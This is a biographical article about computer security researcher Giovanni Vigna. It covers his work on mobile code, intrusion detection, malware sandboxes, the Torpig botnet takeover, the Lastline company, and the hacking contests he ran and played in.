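# Giovanni Vigna: a career in computer security, from Milan to AI agents

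## Education in Milan and academic career at Santa Barbara

Giovanni Vigna is a computer security researcher and a Distinguished Professor in the Department of Computer Science at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). According to his home page, *Giovanni Vigna*, as of 2026 he also directs ACTION, a US research institute on AI agents for cybersecurity, co-directs UCSB's Security Lab (SecLab), and heads a threat analysis unit at the technology company Broadcom. He founded the hacking team Shellphish, co-founded the anti-malware company Lastline, and runs the iCTF, a yearly hacking contest.

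Four terms recur throughout his work. A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. Malware is software written to harm, spy on or take over a computer. Intrusion detection means watching a network or computer for signs of an attack.

Vigna earned a master's degree with honors in 1994 and a doctorate in 1998, both at the Politecnico di Milano, according to a SecLab biography at UC Santa Barbara. In an interview with his old department, DEIB Community's *Giovanni Vigna*, he says he became interested in security as a teenager, when he began to read about programming and computer viruses. He found Carlo Ghezzi's software engineering course the most enlightening, and Ghezzi later supervised his doctorate. His master's thesis, which he wrote with his fellow student Antonio Carzaniga,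 was also in software engineering and covered the design of SPADE-1, a system for describing and running a team's software development process. But two Politecnico technical reports on his UC Santa Barbara publication list show an early interest in security, one from 1995 on the automated analysis of audit trails (the logs a computer keeps of who did what) and one from 1996 on the security of TCP/IP, the basic protocols of the internet.

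### Mobile code

His doctoral subject was mobile code, programs sent over a network to run on the computer that receives them, such as the scripts in a web page. In the 1990s many researchers hoped for a more ambitious form called the mobile agent, a program that could stop on one machine, move to another with its memory of what it had done, and continue there.

Several programming languages for mobile code already existed. In *Designing Distributed Applications with Mobile Code Paradigms*, Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna (1997) set aside the details of those languages and asked which designs were possible and when each made sense. The designs differ in where the code, the data and the running program are. Suppose a user wants one figure from a huge archive on a distant machine. In the ordinary client-server design, the archive's machine already holds the search program and the user only sends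 a request. With remote evaluation, the user sends a program to the archive's machine, which runs it and returns the answer. With code on demand, the user already has the data and fetches the program. A mobile agent is a running program that moves to the archive, searches it, and carries its findings to the next archive. Moving the program is worthwhile when it is smaller than the data that would otherwise cross the network. In the journal article *Understanding Code Mobility*, Fuggetta, Picco and Vigna (1998) argued more generally that older ways of building distributed software were too rigid for something the size of the internet.

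Mobile code may be malicious, so a host (the computer that runs the code) needs protection from it. Less obviously, the code also needs protection from the host. *A Security Model for Aglets* (Karjoth, Lange and Oshima, 1997), an article about IBM's mobile agent system, describes how a host could implant its own tasks in an agent, so that the agent's owner pays for them, or alter the agent's state and ruin its reputation.

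Protecting the host is easier than protecting the agent, because the host controls the machine and can confine the code or refuse to run it. The host also executes every one of the agent's instructions, so it can read and change whatever the agent carries. For example, if an agent visits three airlines' computers to compare fares, the second airline could look up the first one's price and undercut it by a cent, or delete it.

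In papers from 1997 and 1998, Vigna proposed cryptographic tracing. While the agent runs, the host logs which instructions it executes and which values it receives from outside, such as a fare from the airline's database. The host then computes a short fingerprint of the log, signs it and sends it with the agent, but keeps the log. If the owner later suspects fraud, they ask for the log, check it against the signed fingerprint and rerun the agent with the logged inputs. If the result differs from what the host passed on, the owner can tell that the host tampered with the agent, and the signature ties the tampering to that host. The method catches cheating only afterwards, and only if the owner asks for the log. It also does nothing about a host that merely reads the agent's secrets, since the log doesn't record such reading.

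The 1998 paper on tracing appeared in *Mobile Agents and Security*, a volume Vigna edited that covered both protecting hosts from agents and protecting agents from hosts. In one chapter, George Necula and Peter Lee described code that arrives with a proof of its own safety, which the host can check before running it. In another, Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin looked for ways to protect agents from malicious hosts. NIST, the US standards institute, later divided the defenses the same way in a survey of the field and listed execution tracing among those that protect agents.

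Mobile agents never caught on as their supporters had hoped. Vigna published *Mobile Agents: Ten Reasons For Failure* in 2004 and almost nothing on the subject after that. He returned to it once, in a retrospective with his two co-authors of 1997. In *Is Code Still Moving Around?*, Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna (2007) judged that their classification had proved useful for understanding designs and technologies that involve moving code.

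### Santa Barbara, Kemmerer and STAT

Vigna arrived at UCSB on October 1, 1997, four months before the date on his doctoral thesis. Ghezzi had put him in touch with Richard Kemmerer, a UCSB professor, who invited him for a six-month postdoctoral stay. Vigna told DEIB Community that he liked the place, the projects began to attract significant funding, and he stayed. UCSB made him an assistant professor in 2000. His own pages don't list the years of his promotions between that post and his present rank.

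Vigna calls Kemmerer his second "academic father," after Ghezzi. According to Kemmerer's *Resume*, he had been at UCSB since 1979 and headed its computer science department from 1993 to 1997. He had come to security through formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, and had written his dissertation on verifying a secure version of Unix. He and Vigna tested the online banking service of a large international bank and compared the security of three mobile agent systems, but most of their joint work was on intrusion detection and centered on STAT.

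Kemmerer and his students began work on STAT, the State Transition Analysis Technique, in the early 1990s, before Vigna came. It describes an attack as a series of states the target passes through, from a safe initial state to a compromised final one, and the events that move it from each state to the next. The detector watches the stream of events, tracks how far each possible attack has progressed, and raises an alarm when one reaches its final state.

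An old attack on Unix machines is a small example. A user could keep a file named .rhosts in their home directory, listing computers from which they could log in without a password. Some machines also ran a file transfer (FTP) service that mistakenly let outsiders write to an account's home directory. An attacker could then proceed as follows, while the detector tracked each step.

1. The system starts in a safe state, and the detector waits for a first event that matches the description.
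2. Someone uses the file transfer service to create a .rhosts file in an account's home directory. The detector moves to an intermediate state and remembers which account it was.
3. Someone logs in to that same account from another computer without a password. The detector reaches the final state and raises the alarm.

Neither event is alarming alone, since people upload files and log in remotely all the time. Their order matters, and both must involve the same account. If an administrator deletes the file before anyone logs in, the danger is over and the detector can return to the safe state. The description covers what happens to the system, so it applies whichever program the attacker used to create the file and whatever they typed. This makes the detector harder to fool than one that looks for a fixed string of text in the traffic.

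Vigna extended this approach beyond the single machine. In 1998 he and Kemmerer published NetSTAT, which applied it to network traffic. They and Steve Eckmann designed STATL, a language for writing the attack descriptions, which they presented in 2000 and published in full in 2002. Versions for web servers and wireless networks followed. By 2003 Vigna, Kemmerer and Fredrik Valeur were writing about a "family" of intrusion detection systems, using the software engineering term for programs that share a common core.

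Like every method that works from descriptions of known attacks, STAT misses new ones. The alternative is anomaly detection, in which a program learns from past data what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it. This can catch unknown attacks, but it also raises false alarms when legitimate behavior changes. Vigna's group also took up this approach in 2003, applying it first to attacks on websites and to the requests that programs make to the operating system. His main collaborator on this work was Christopher Kruegel.

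### The Security Lab

Kruegel and Vigna first published together in May 2002, in a paper with Valeur and Kemmerer on detectors like STAT, which have to remember partial attacks and so cannot keep up with a very fast network link. Their solution was to split the traffic among several detectors so that all the evidence of any one attack reaches the same detector. In 2005 Kruegel, Valeur and Vigna wrote a book on combining the alerts of many detectors, and since then Kruegel has co-authored most of the papers on Vigna's publication list. The two now direct the SecLab together, and Kruegel's main subjects, malware detection and vulnerability analysis, have become the lab's.

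The SecLab belongs to iSecLab, a network of university security groups in Europe and the United States that write papers together and exchange researchers. Engin Kirda, later the third founder of Lastline, was a frequent co-author from 2005 on. Lorenzo Cavallaro was one of the researchers who moved between such groups. He worked on botnets (networks of hijacked computers) as a postdoctoral researcher with Kruegel and Vigna in 2008 and 2009, then went to the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam and later to Royal Holloway, University of London. He and Vigna were still publishing together in 2024.

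Many of the lab's doctoral students became professors. Adam Doupé, Yan Shoshitaishvili and Ruoyu Wang went to Arizona State University, Antonio Bianchi and Aravind Machiry to Purdue, Gianluca Stringhini to University College London and then Boston University, and William Robertson to Northeastern. They have tended to keep working with their former supervisors. *A Prestigious Recognition*, UC Santa Barbara's article on Vigna's election as a fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), describes an $11.7 million project for the US defense research agency DARPA in which he had six partners outside the university, five of whom had earned their doctorates in the SecLab.

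Vigna told DEIB Community that a professor in a research lab has a broader but "inevitably more superficial" view, while students study problems in depth and bring back the most valuable findings.

### Voting machines

The lab's work reached a wider public in 2007, when California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned a "Top-to-Bottom Review" of the state's electronic voting systems. UCSB tested Sequoia Voting Systems' machines, while other teams tested those from Diebold and Hart InterCivic. The three companies' machines served 43 of California's 58 counties and 9 million of its 15.7 million registered voters, according to UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB's Security Group led by professors Kemmerer and Vigna find potentially serious security flaws*. Vigna and Kemmerer led a team of eight, including Valeur, Robertson and Davide Balzarotti. They worked as a "red team", playing the attacker,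 and had a little over four weeks from June 12.

The team got past both the physical and the software protections of the Sequoia system. It then showed how a determined attacker could use the flaws to change or invalidate the result of an election. Bowen released the key findings on July 27. Sequoia published a response, and the UCSB group wrote a rebuttal.

A test of this kind shows what an attacker with skill, time and a machine to practice on could do. It does not estimate how likely such an attack is in a real polling place with staff and seals, and the team did not report that anyone had ever tampered with a vote. Bowen nevertheless ordered repairs on August 3, to be made before the spring 2008 elections, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *UCSB's Security Group Finds Flaws in Voting Machines* (2007). Vigna thought the repairs could be ready in time, but told the newspaper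 there was "no way you can have an electronic voting system that is completely secure."

Ohio ran a similar review that year, called EVEREST. Vigna, Patrick McDaniel and Matt Blaze were the three lead names on its December report. The Santa Barbara team published two academic papers about its experience, in 2008 and 2010.

### Program chairs and honors

Leading computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where the program chair runs the review that decides which papers are accepted. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Bio*, Vigna was program chair of RAID, a conference on intrusion detection, in 2003; the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2009; the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2010 and 2011; and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) in 2020 and 2021. He shared the role at the IEEE symposium with David Evans and then Somesh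 Jha, and at CCS with Jonathan Katz and then Elaine Shi. He has chaired the program at three of the four conferences that dominate computer security. The fourth is the USENIX Security Symposium, where he has published often.

Both of the main professional societies in computing have made him a fellow. The IEEE made him one of 296 new fellows in its class of 2018, for "contributions to internet security and cybercrime prevention" (Fernandez, 2017, *'High Honors'*; year confirmed in IEEE Computer Society, 2017). The ACM included him in its 58-member class of 2019. UC Santa Barbara said the ACM had recognised his "seminal contributions" in mobile code, intrusion detection, malware detection and vulnerability analysis, which is nearly the order in which he took up the subjects. The university reported at the time that other researchers had cited his work more than 26,000 times and that he had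 been among the three most prolific authors at the four big conferences for almost two decades.

Kruegel became an ACM fellow in the class of 2023 (TMCnet, *2023 ACM Fellows*, 2024) and an IEEE fellow in 2025 (UC Santa Barbara, *Christopher Kruegel named 2025 IEEE Fellow*). In 2016, Google gave Vigna a $100,000 research award for his work on detecting malware, with no conditions on how he spent it (Schaffhauser, *UC Santa Barbara Prof Lands Malware Award from Google*, 2016).

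## Malware research, Lastline and later industry roles

Vigna began researching malware around 2004, with a focus on evasive malware, according to *Ideas to Innovation*, his slides on turning research into a company. Thousands of new malicious programs were appearing every day, too many for people to analyze by hand. Security companies therefore ran suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and recorded what each one did. Evasive malware checks for signs of a sandbox and, if it finds any, exits or does something harmless so that the file passes as clean.

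### Anubis and the detection of evasive malware

A sandbox usually runs on a simulated computer or on a virtual machine (software that lets one physical computer act as several), and both leave traces that are hard to remove. Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues reported in *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (2010) that the settings database of a typical copy of Windows running on VMware's virtual machine contained the word "VMware" more than 300 times. A program can also test for small errors in how a simulated processor carries out instructions, or measure how long its own code takes to run, since simulation is slower than real hardware.

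Vigna, Kruegel and Engin Kirda were co-authors of that paper. They worked with Anubis, a public service that ran Windows programs for anyone who submitted them. Vigna's slides list Anubis among the systems he built, but a footnote credits it to Kruegel and Kirda. Bayer (2009) wrote that it grew out of TTAnalyze, his master's thesis at the Technical University of Vienna, where Kirda and Kruegel had founded iSecLab in 2005. Bayer, Habibi and colleagues explained in *A View on Current Malware Behaviors* that Anubis recorded a program's network traffic and its calls to important Windows functions, and tracked how data moved through the program.

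To find evasive programs, Balzarotti and colleagues ran each one on an ordinary machine and in the Anubis sandbox, then compared the requests it made to the operating system. Because a program can behave differently on two runs for reasons unrelated to evasion, such as a different time on the clock, they recorded the result of every request on the ordinary machine and supplied the same results in Anubis. If the program still behaved differently, it had probably detected the sandbox.

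At that time, fewer than 1% of the programs in the Anubis database used tricks that the researchers knew could defeat Anubis. Four years later, in *BareCloud*, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014) compared several sandboxes with a physical machine that had no monitoring software, and found 5,835 evasive programs among 110,005 recent ones, or about 5%. The two figures don't give a growth rate, because the first counts only programs that used known tricks, while the second counts any program that behaved differently on the physical machine.

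### Wepawet

In November 2008, the Santa Barbara lab opened Wepawet to the public. It was a counterpart to Anubis that analyzed web pages instead of programs, looking for drive-by downloads. In these attacks, a script on a page exploits a vulnerability in the visitor's browser or a plug-in to install malware. The page often belongs to a legitimate site that attackers have altered.

*Detection and Analysis of Drive-by-Download Attacks and Malicious JavaScript Code* (Cova, Kruegel and Vigna, 2010) described how Wepawet worked. Wepawet opened each page in a simulated browser that reported having any plug-in the script requested, so it could observe an exploit without the vulnerable plug-in installed. It visited the page twice, identifying itself as a different browser each time, because many attack pages send different code to different browsers. After the script finished, Wepawet ran any functions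 the script had defined but not used. Throughout, it measured ten features, including the number of redirections to other sites, the amount of memory the script filled with text, and the values the script passed to plug-ins. An anomaly detector trained on ordinary pages then scored how unusual these measurements were.

The detector missed two of 823 malicious pages and scripts (0.2%), while the antivirus program ClamAV missed 80.6%. The test favored Wepawet somewhat, since it had already flagged 341 of the samples. But among 202 scripts that the team had collected independently of both tools, from malware forums and similar sites, Wepawet missed one and ClamAV missed 152. It also raised few false alarms. In a crawl of 115,706 pages, it flagged 137, and the team confirmed that 122 of them launched attacks.

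### The Torpig takeover

A drive-by download often made the victim's computer part of a botnet under a criminal's control. In early 2009 eight Santa Barbara researchers, including Vigna, Kruegel and Kemmerer, took over a botnet called Torpig for ten days. Torpig stole passwords and card numbers from browsers, email programs and other software, and sent them to the criminals' server every twenty minutes. It could also insert a false form into a real bank's web page while the address and padlock in the browser still looked right.

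*Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) explains how the team gained control of the botnet. The infected machines had to find the criminals' server, and a fixed address would have been easy to shut down. Each machine therefore computed a new domain name every week from the date and tried it with .com, .net and .biz in turn. Anyone who knew the formula could compute the same names, and the criminals had not registered all of them in advance. The team computed the names for the three weeks from January 25, bought the .com and .net domains, and set up a server that gave the reply the machines expected. The machines then sent it their stolen data.

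On January 31 the team temporarily lost its .com name after an abuse complaint, but the machines switched to the .net one. The team lost control on February 4, when the criminals sent out a new version of Torpig with a different formula.

The takeover gave the team an unusually exact count of infected machines. Researchers often estimated a botnet's size from the number of internet (IP) addresses that contacted its server, which in this case was 1,247,642 over the ten days. Using an identifier that each copy of Torpig sent, normally computed from the machine's hard disk, the team counted only 182,800 infected machines. Most of the difference arose because internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses, and one machine appeared under 694. Providers' practices also distorted comparisons between countries. Germany had twice as many addresses as the United States, but fewer than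 half as many infected machines.

Several computers in a home or office can share one address, which leads to undercounting, but this error was much smaller overall. Counting addresses over a single hour came within 1.3% of the count of identifiers on average, because few machines changed address that quickly. Stone-Gross and colleagues concluded that many published botnet sizes were probably too high.

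The machines sent almost 70 gigabytes of data, including login details for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions and the numbers of 1,660 payment cards. The team estimated the black-market value of the accounts and cards at between $83,000 and $8.3 million. The range is wide because the team relied on a report by the security company Symantec that listed prices from $10 to $1,000 for a stolen bank account. About 28% of the victims whose logins Torpig stole had used the same username and password on more than one site. Vigna told InternetNews.com, in *Researchers Seize Botnet, Peer Into Net’s Dark Side*, that many victims were not running the latest version of their operating system or browser.

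The team now held the stolen data. It adopted two principles from earlier work on research ethics: keep harm to the victims as low as possible, and collect enough information to notify them. Its server acknowledged what the infected machines sent but never gave them new instructions. If it had not replied, the machines would have switched to the .biz domains, which the criminals owned. An empty configuration file might have stopped the false bank forms, but the researchers did not send one because they feared unforeseen effects on a critical machine such as a hospital server.

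The researchers encrypted the traffic they recorded and deleted each file from their rented servers after downloading it. They worked with internet providers, the FBI and the US Department of Defense to notify victims, which also led to the suspension of the criminals' current domain names. They called notifying the 410 institutions "a monumental effort." Out of caution, they left the malware running on the victims' computers, which therefore stayed infected.

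### The founding of Lastline

Vigna founded Lastline with Kruegel and Kirda, who was by then at Northeastern University. The company sold protection against malware, and Vigna became its chief technology officer. In Vigna's account, Anubis and Wepawet had taught them to run analysis systems on a large scale. The files and pages that people submitted had also given them "a very good idea of what's bad out there," which competitors could not easily copy.

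UC Santa Barbara dates Lastline's founding to 2010, while Lastline (2014) gave 2011 in a press release. The funding history probably explains the difference, because the founders began without money and the company took shape over several years. In 2011 they raised money from angel investors, individuals who back very young companies. In 2012 they used a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

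| Year | Money raised | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | None | |
| 2011 | $900,000 from angel investors | Salaries, including a chief executive's |
| 2012 | $2.8 million convertible note | Time to wait for the right moment to raise more |
| 2013 | $10 million | A sales force |
| 2014 | $10 million | Growth |
| 2017 | $28.5 million | Sales, marketing and product development |

The entries up to 2014 come from Vigna's slides, and the last round, which Thomvest Ventures led, comes from Lastline's announcement. Together the entries add up to $52.2 million, the total CRN's *VMware To Buy Network Detection And Response Firm Lastline* reported in 2020.

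Lastline's first product supplied constantly updated threat information to a "reverse firewall," which checks the traffic leaving a network and can catch an infected computer contacting its controller. Vigna's slides give two possible reasons for dropping it: there were too few customers, or they did not use it in the right way. Its replacement, a product for large organizations, combined the threat information with the founders' analysis tools. By 2013 Lastline was selling this as Previct, which analyzed incoming traffic, searched outgoing traffic for signs of infection, and grouped related events into incidents.

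Vigna's advice to other academics is mostly about business. He tells them to find a mentor who has already built a company, preferably one with an academic background, and to settle who owns the intellectual property before they start, because investors will worry about it. "Selling is everything," he writes, and he would rather sell a mediocre product than fail to sell an excellent one. He also stresses the importance of the founding team. The slides name seven people besides the three founders, all of whom had studied or done postdoctoral research at Santa Barbara or Vienna. They included Brett Stone-Gross and Marco Cova, who are listed first and second on the Torpig paper. More iSecLab students joined later, and Lastline often sponsored the lab, according to iSecLab's *Sponsors*.

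### Full-system emulation

Lastline's main technical argument was that its sandbox could observe more of a program's behavior than an ordinary sandbox could. Programs open files and send data over the network through requests to the operating system, and an ordinary sandbox records these requests. Many such sandboxes run malware in a virtual machine, where its instructions run directly on the real processor, so they can observe little of what the malware does between requests. Lastline instead simulated the processor and memory in software and installed a real copy of Windows on top, which allowed its sandbox to monitor every instruction.

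In *Full System Emulation*, a 2014 Lastline white paper, Kruegel gave the example of malware that checked for Qemu, the simulator on which Anubis was built. The malware got the names of the computer's disks from Windows and searched them for the letters "QEMU." A match indicated that it was not running on a real victim's machine.

An ordinary sandbox records only that the program requested the disk names, which is harmless in itself. If the sandbox's makers already know the trick, they can return a false name, but malware writers can then check for something else. A sandbox with full-system emulation tracks the disk name through the program's memory. It detects that the program compares the name with "QEMU" and that the program's next step depends on the result. It can then explore both outcomes, including what the malware would do on a victim's computer.

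Following every instruction also helps the emulator handle malware that delays its harmful behavior. A sandbox can spend only a few minutes on each file, so some malware starts with a long, pointless loop, which may make no requests. The emulator can detect such a loop and either run it faster by no longer recording it in detail or force the program to skip it.

Emulation is slow, so Kruegel proposed examining only the suspicious program closely and translating its instructions into a faster form. An emulator also provides only instructions and bytes in memory, so developers need detailed knowledge of Windows to work out which files and processes these belong to.

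Lastline claimed more in its marketing than its founders had in their research. In 2014 it described its sandbox as "remaining invisible to the malware itself." Balzarotti and colleagues, including all three founders, had called making Anubis invisible to individual checks "clearly an uphill battle," because an emulator cannot match the timing of a real machine and may differ from it in other ways. Kruegel's argument is more persuasive because it only requires the sandbox to detect a check and bypass it, not to be invisible. His examples cover checks of Windows settings and delaying loops, but not checks for errors in the simulated processor.

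The performance figures come from Lastline and VMware, which both had a commercial interest in the product. In 2017 Lastline said that its product had detected every threat with no false alarms in a 2016 test by NSS Labs, a testing company. Gillis (2020), a VMware executive, wrote in *VMware Announces Intent to Acquire Lastline* that Lastline ran more than 5 million files a day and protected more than 20 million users. Gillis also wrote that it detected twice as many malicious files as a system that used signatures, which are fixed patterns of known malware, but did not name that system or identify the files used in the comparison.

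### VMware and Broadcom

VMware announced on June 4, 2020, that it would buy Lastline. It completed the purchase on June 18 and did not disclose the price.

VMware's executives stressed the people they were gaining. Gillis wrote that people mattered more than algorithms and counted 15 PhDs and academics on Lastline's staff. In *Building a World-Class Threat Research Organization with Intent to Acquire Lastline* (2020), Wang promised them "room and freedom to continue doing meaningful academic research." The analyst Holger Mueller saw the deal partly as a way to hire a team, according to SiliconANGLE's *VMware buys Lastline to improve malware threat detection* (2020).

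ITPro's *VMware ‘prepares to cut jobs’ after snapping up Lastline* repeated a TechCrunch report that VMware would cut about 40% of Lastline's staff, or roughly 50 people. Those figures don't quite match CRN's count of 156 employees, 40% of which would be 62. TechCrunch relied on an unnamed source, and VMware declined to comment.

Broadcom, a maker of computer chips and business software, bought VMware in November 2023. Vigna has led a group at Broadcom since then, alongside his professorship. His UC Santa Barbara biography gives the group two names. It is the "Advance Threat Prevention group" in the English text and the "Threat Analysis Unit" in the Italian text, which matches his home page. Both texts place the group in the same Broadcom business unit, so they probably describe the same job. VMware already had a Threat Analysis Unit when it bought Lastline, and intended that unit to work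 with Lastline's team.

Broadcom still sells malware sandboxing as part of vDefend, its security software for private clouds, which are computing systems that organizations run for their own use. In August 2026 it announced a version that it says analyzes suspicious files entirely within the customer's own network. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom updates VMware security for AI-era threats* (2026) reported that the same update added AI assistants and was meant to help companies defend against attackers who use AI.

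## Hacking contests, Shellphish and the first autonomous hacking system

Vigna has organized hacking contests since 2001 and has played in them for almost as long. In a capture the flag (CTF) contest, teams score by breaking into computer systems that the organizers have prepared. In the attack-defense format, each team also defends its own system.

### How an attack-defense contest works

Every team gets an identical copy of a server that runs several programs (the "services") with deliberate vulnerabilities. Each team looks for the vulnerabilities in its own copy, fixes them, and exploits them on the other teams' servers. Each service holds a secret string, the flag, which attackers steal and submit to the organizers as proof that their attack worked.

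A team could protect its flags by switching its services off, so the organizers run a program called a scorebot that repeatedly checks that every service works. *Ten Years of iCTF* (Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a small social network where the flag is a user's status, visible only after logging in. The scorebot has the password and logs in normally, while an attacker has to find another way to read the status. The scorebot also disguises its visits as traffic from other teams, because otherwise a team could keep the service running for the scorebot alone.

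In this example of one round, with invented numbers, four teams, Red, Blue, Green and Gold, each run a forum, a shop and a mail service. A service earns its owner 10 points if it works and nobody has stolen its flag, and each stolen flag earns the thief 5 points.

- Red has repaired its forum (10 points) and steals the forum flags of Blue and Gold (10 points). Green has repaired its forum too. Red's hurried repair of its shop broke the login page (0 points), and Blue steals its mail flag (0 points). Red's total is 20.
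- Blue loses its forum flag to Red (0 points), but its shop and mail services are fine (20 points), and it steals the mail flags of all three opponents (15 points). Blue's total is 35.

Red's bad repair lost it more points than the vulnerability would have, because nobody had an exploit for the shop in that round. Red would have scored 30 if it had left the shop alone.

### The iCTF

Vigna ran his first live exercises for his own classes in 2001 and 2002. According to Shellphish's *iCTF*, the contest's official history, he opened them to other American universities in December 2003, and teams from Austria, Germany, Italy and Norway joined in 2004. The history reports fourteen teams in 2003, but Vigna and colleagues report seven. The history lists seven institutions, so the lower figure may be the number of universities.

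The organizers changed the game almost every year from 2008 on.

| Year | Teams | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 39 | Each team attacks its own copy of a terrorist network to defuse a bomb |
| 2009 | 57 | Teams attack the browsers of simulated users and build a botnet |
| 2010 | 73 | Attacks count only at certain times, and a detector temporarily locks out teams it catches |
| 2011 | 89 | Teams "launder" money through exploits that carry different risks |
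| 2012 | 92 | Teams hand their exploits to the organizers, who run them |
| 2013 | 123 | Same method, with a nuclear theme |
| 2015 | 35 | Each team must contribute a vulnerable service |
| 2017 | More than 280 | Anyone can enter, and the contest runs in Amazon's cloud |
| 2019 | Almost 400 | Services run in containers, a lighter alternative to virtual machines |

The team numbers up to 2013 come from Vigna and colleagues, and the later ones come from the official history. Some of the designs were also useful for research. In 2008, for example, the organizers recorded many teams attacking identical networks at once, and researchers later used the data to study how to predict an attacker's next step.

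Vigna and colleagues openly described the problems with their contest software. One year, every part of it read and wrote the central database directly, so a change to the database broke other people's code. In another design, the database sent each change in the game to the other components, and the organizers had to restart it when this failed. They eventually had each component request updates when it needed them. In 2010 they released a simplified version of the software for other teachers, but it could do little and was hard to set up. A better version followed, and in 2017 *Shell We Play A Game?*, by Trickel, Disperati and colleagues, presented CTFs as a service for security education.

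Live contests are hard to run because one fault can ruin months of work, and once the players have seen the services, the organizers can't fairly reuse them. Only eight of the top 50 contests on the website CTFtime were of this kind in 2014. The others set standalone puzzles, and Vigna and colleagues compared these contests to a take-home test and did not consider them proper CTFs. The iCTF switched to puzzles in 2023, gave players a week to solve them, and held separate competitions for high school students and undergraduates. It kept that format in 2024, and the organizers postponed the 2025 edition to March 2026.

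### Learning by attacking

Vika Felmetsger, one of Vigna's graduate students, called his network security class her real introduction to practical security. Every student wrote exploits for real programs on a test network and played in two capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, she said in TaoSecurity's *Interview with Def Con CTF Winning Team Member Vika Felmetsger* (2005).

Vigna thinks students learn most before the contest, when they study earlier contests, plan their defenses and write tools. In one survey of players, half had written tools specifically for the event. The contest then tests their teamwork while a capable opponent attacks them.

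Critics object that such contests teach people to break software rather than build it. Crispin Cowan of the software company Novell had a narrower complaint about the 2005 contest at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. His team had specialized in moving the services to a hardened operating system, but that year the organizers kept control of the servers. Cowan said in *Annual hacking game teaches security lessons* (Lemos, 2005) that teams could do little to defend their services and that the scoring made defense almost worthless. An organizer replied that they had deliberately played down defense, "because it is a hacking competition, after all," but that uptime still affected the score.

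Gary McGraw, who writes about software security, took up the wider objection with Vigna in August 2011 on *Show 065* of McGraw's podcast. They discussed how a CTF might include "build security in," the principle of designing software to be secure from the start. Two days after announcing the episode, McGraw (2011) wrote in *Building versus Breaking* that he had nothing against breaking things but was "worried about an overemphasis" on it.

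The objection has some force, because players in an attack-defense contest patch someone else's software under time pressure but don't design it. In the 2015 iCTF they did write a service, though a deliberately flawed one. Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2015) answered the objection more fully in *Build It Break It Fix It* with a contest held over three weekends. Teams write secure software to a specification, attack each other's programs and then fix their own. There is one prize for the best software and another for finding the most bugs.

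### Shellphish

Vigna founded Shellphish in 2005 to play in the DEF CON contest with his graduate students, according to the team's account in Phrack, *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017). UC Santa Barbara also gives 2005. A talk abstract published by the CCC, a German hacker association, gives 2004, probably because a Santa Barbara team had already come second at DEF CON that year.

Shellphish won the contest in 2005. About 180 entrants competed for seven places in the final, and the previous year's winner qualified automatically for the eighth. Over three days in July, Shellphish carried out the most attacks, stole the most flags and performed the most original hacks (19), according to UC Santa Barbara's announcement. Its twelve members included Vigna, Kruegel, Balzarotti, Robertson and Valeur. In *Short Interview with Giovanni Vigna* (Bejtlich, 2005), Vigna said that they "didn't really practice,"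 but that running the iCTF had perhaps given them more experience than other teams.

The team's habit of writing research tools for contests did not always help. In *A Dozen Years of Shellphish*, a set of slides from 2015, Yan Shoshitaishvili described the team's routine as writing tools before a contest, debugging them during it and planning new ones afterwards. The slides list an uptime score of 0% next to the 2009 tool, an intrusion detector.

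Vigna says that Shellphish has played in more DEF CON CTFs than any other team. Former students such as Shoshitaishvili and Ruoyu "Fish" Wang kept playing after they became professors at Arizona State and Purdue, and spread the team to both universities. By 2025 the group included hundreds of people at these universities and others, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025). Shoshitaishvili, Wang and Adam Doupé also run the Shellphish Support Syndicate, set up in 2023 to help the team compete.

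### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In 2016 the defense research agency DARPA held the final of a CTF in which only machines competed. Each entrant was a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds vulnerabilities, proves they are real and repairs them without human help. In 2026 Vigna told McGraw that in an ordinary CTF "you always have the superstar hacker that makes the team win." A contest without people shows what the software can do by itself.

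The contest began with 104 teams, according to UC Santa Barbara's *The Ultimate Capture the Flag Game*. The SecLab had been too busy to apply for DARPA's funded track, but some of its students entered the open qualifying round and built a prototype in two and a half weeks. Although they joked about how often it crashed, it made them one of seven finalists. DARPA gave them $750,000 to build a proper system, which they named Mechanical Phish. The team grew to 13 people, including Vigna, who spent an average of just under three months each on the system.

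The final took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. It lasted 95 rounds of at least five minutes and used 82 challenges, most of them a single program. The machines got the programs in compiled form, without the source code. DARPA had made the task easier by writing a simple operating system, DECREE, with seven system calls (requests a program can make to the operating system) and no files.

As in the iCTF of 2012, the competitors sent their exploits to the organizers, who ran them. An exploit counted if it took control of the address of the program's next instruction and of one other processor register, or if it read four consecutive bytes from a secret area of memory. Competitors could also submit a patched version of each program. Every round, each program earned its team

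score = availability × security × evaluation.

- Availability ran from 0 to 100 and fell if a patch broke the program or slowed it down.
- Security was 2 if no opponent exploited the program in that round, and 1 if any did.
- Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six opponents whose copies the team exploited, so hitting two of them gave 1.33.

A program that worked perfectly, with no successful exploits on either side, therefore earned 100 × 2 × 1 = 200 points a round. If an opponent exploited it, it earned 100. Installing a patch took the program offline for one round, in which it scored 0. A team that patched a program nobody was exploiting lost 200 points immediately, and the patch had to block exploits in two later rounds to make up the loss.

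### Fuzzing, symbolic execution and angr

Mechanical Phish combined two methods to find vulnerabilities. One was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. The team used a fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), as did every other finalist. AFL keeps any input that makes the program take a new step from one piece of code to another, and alters that input further.

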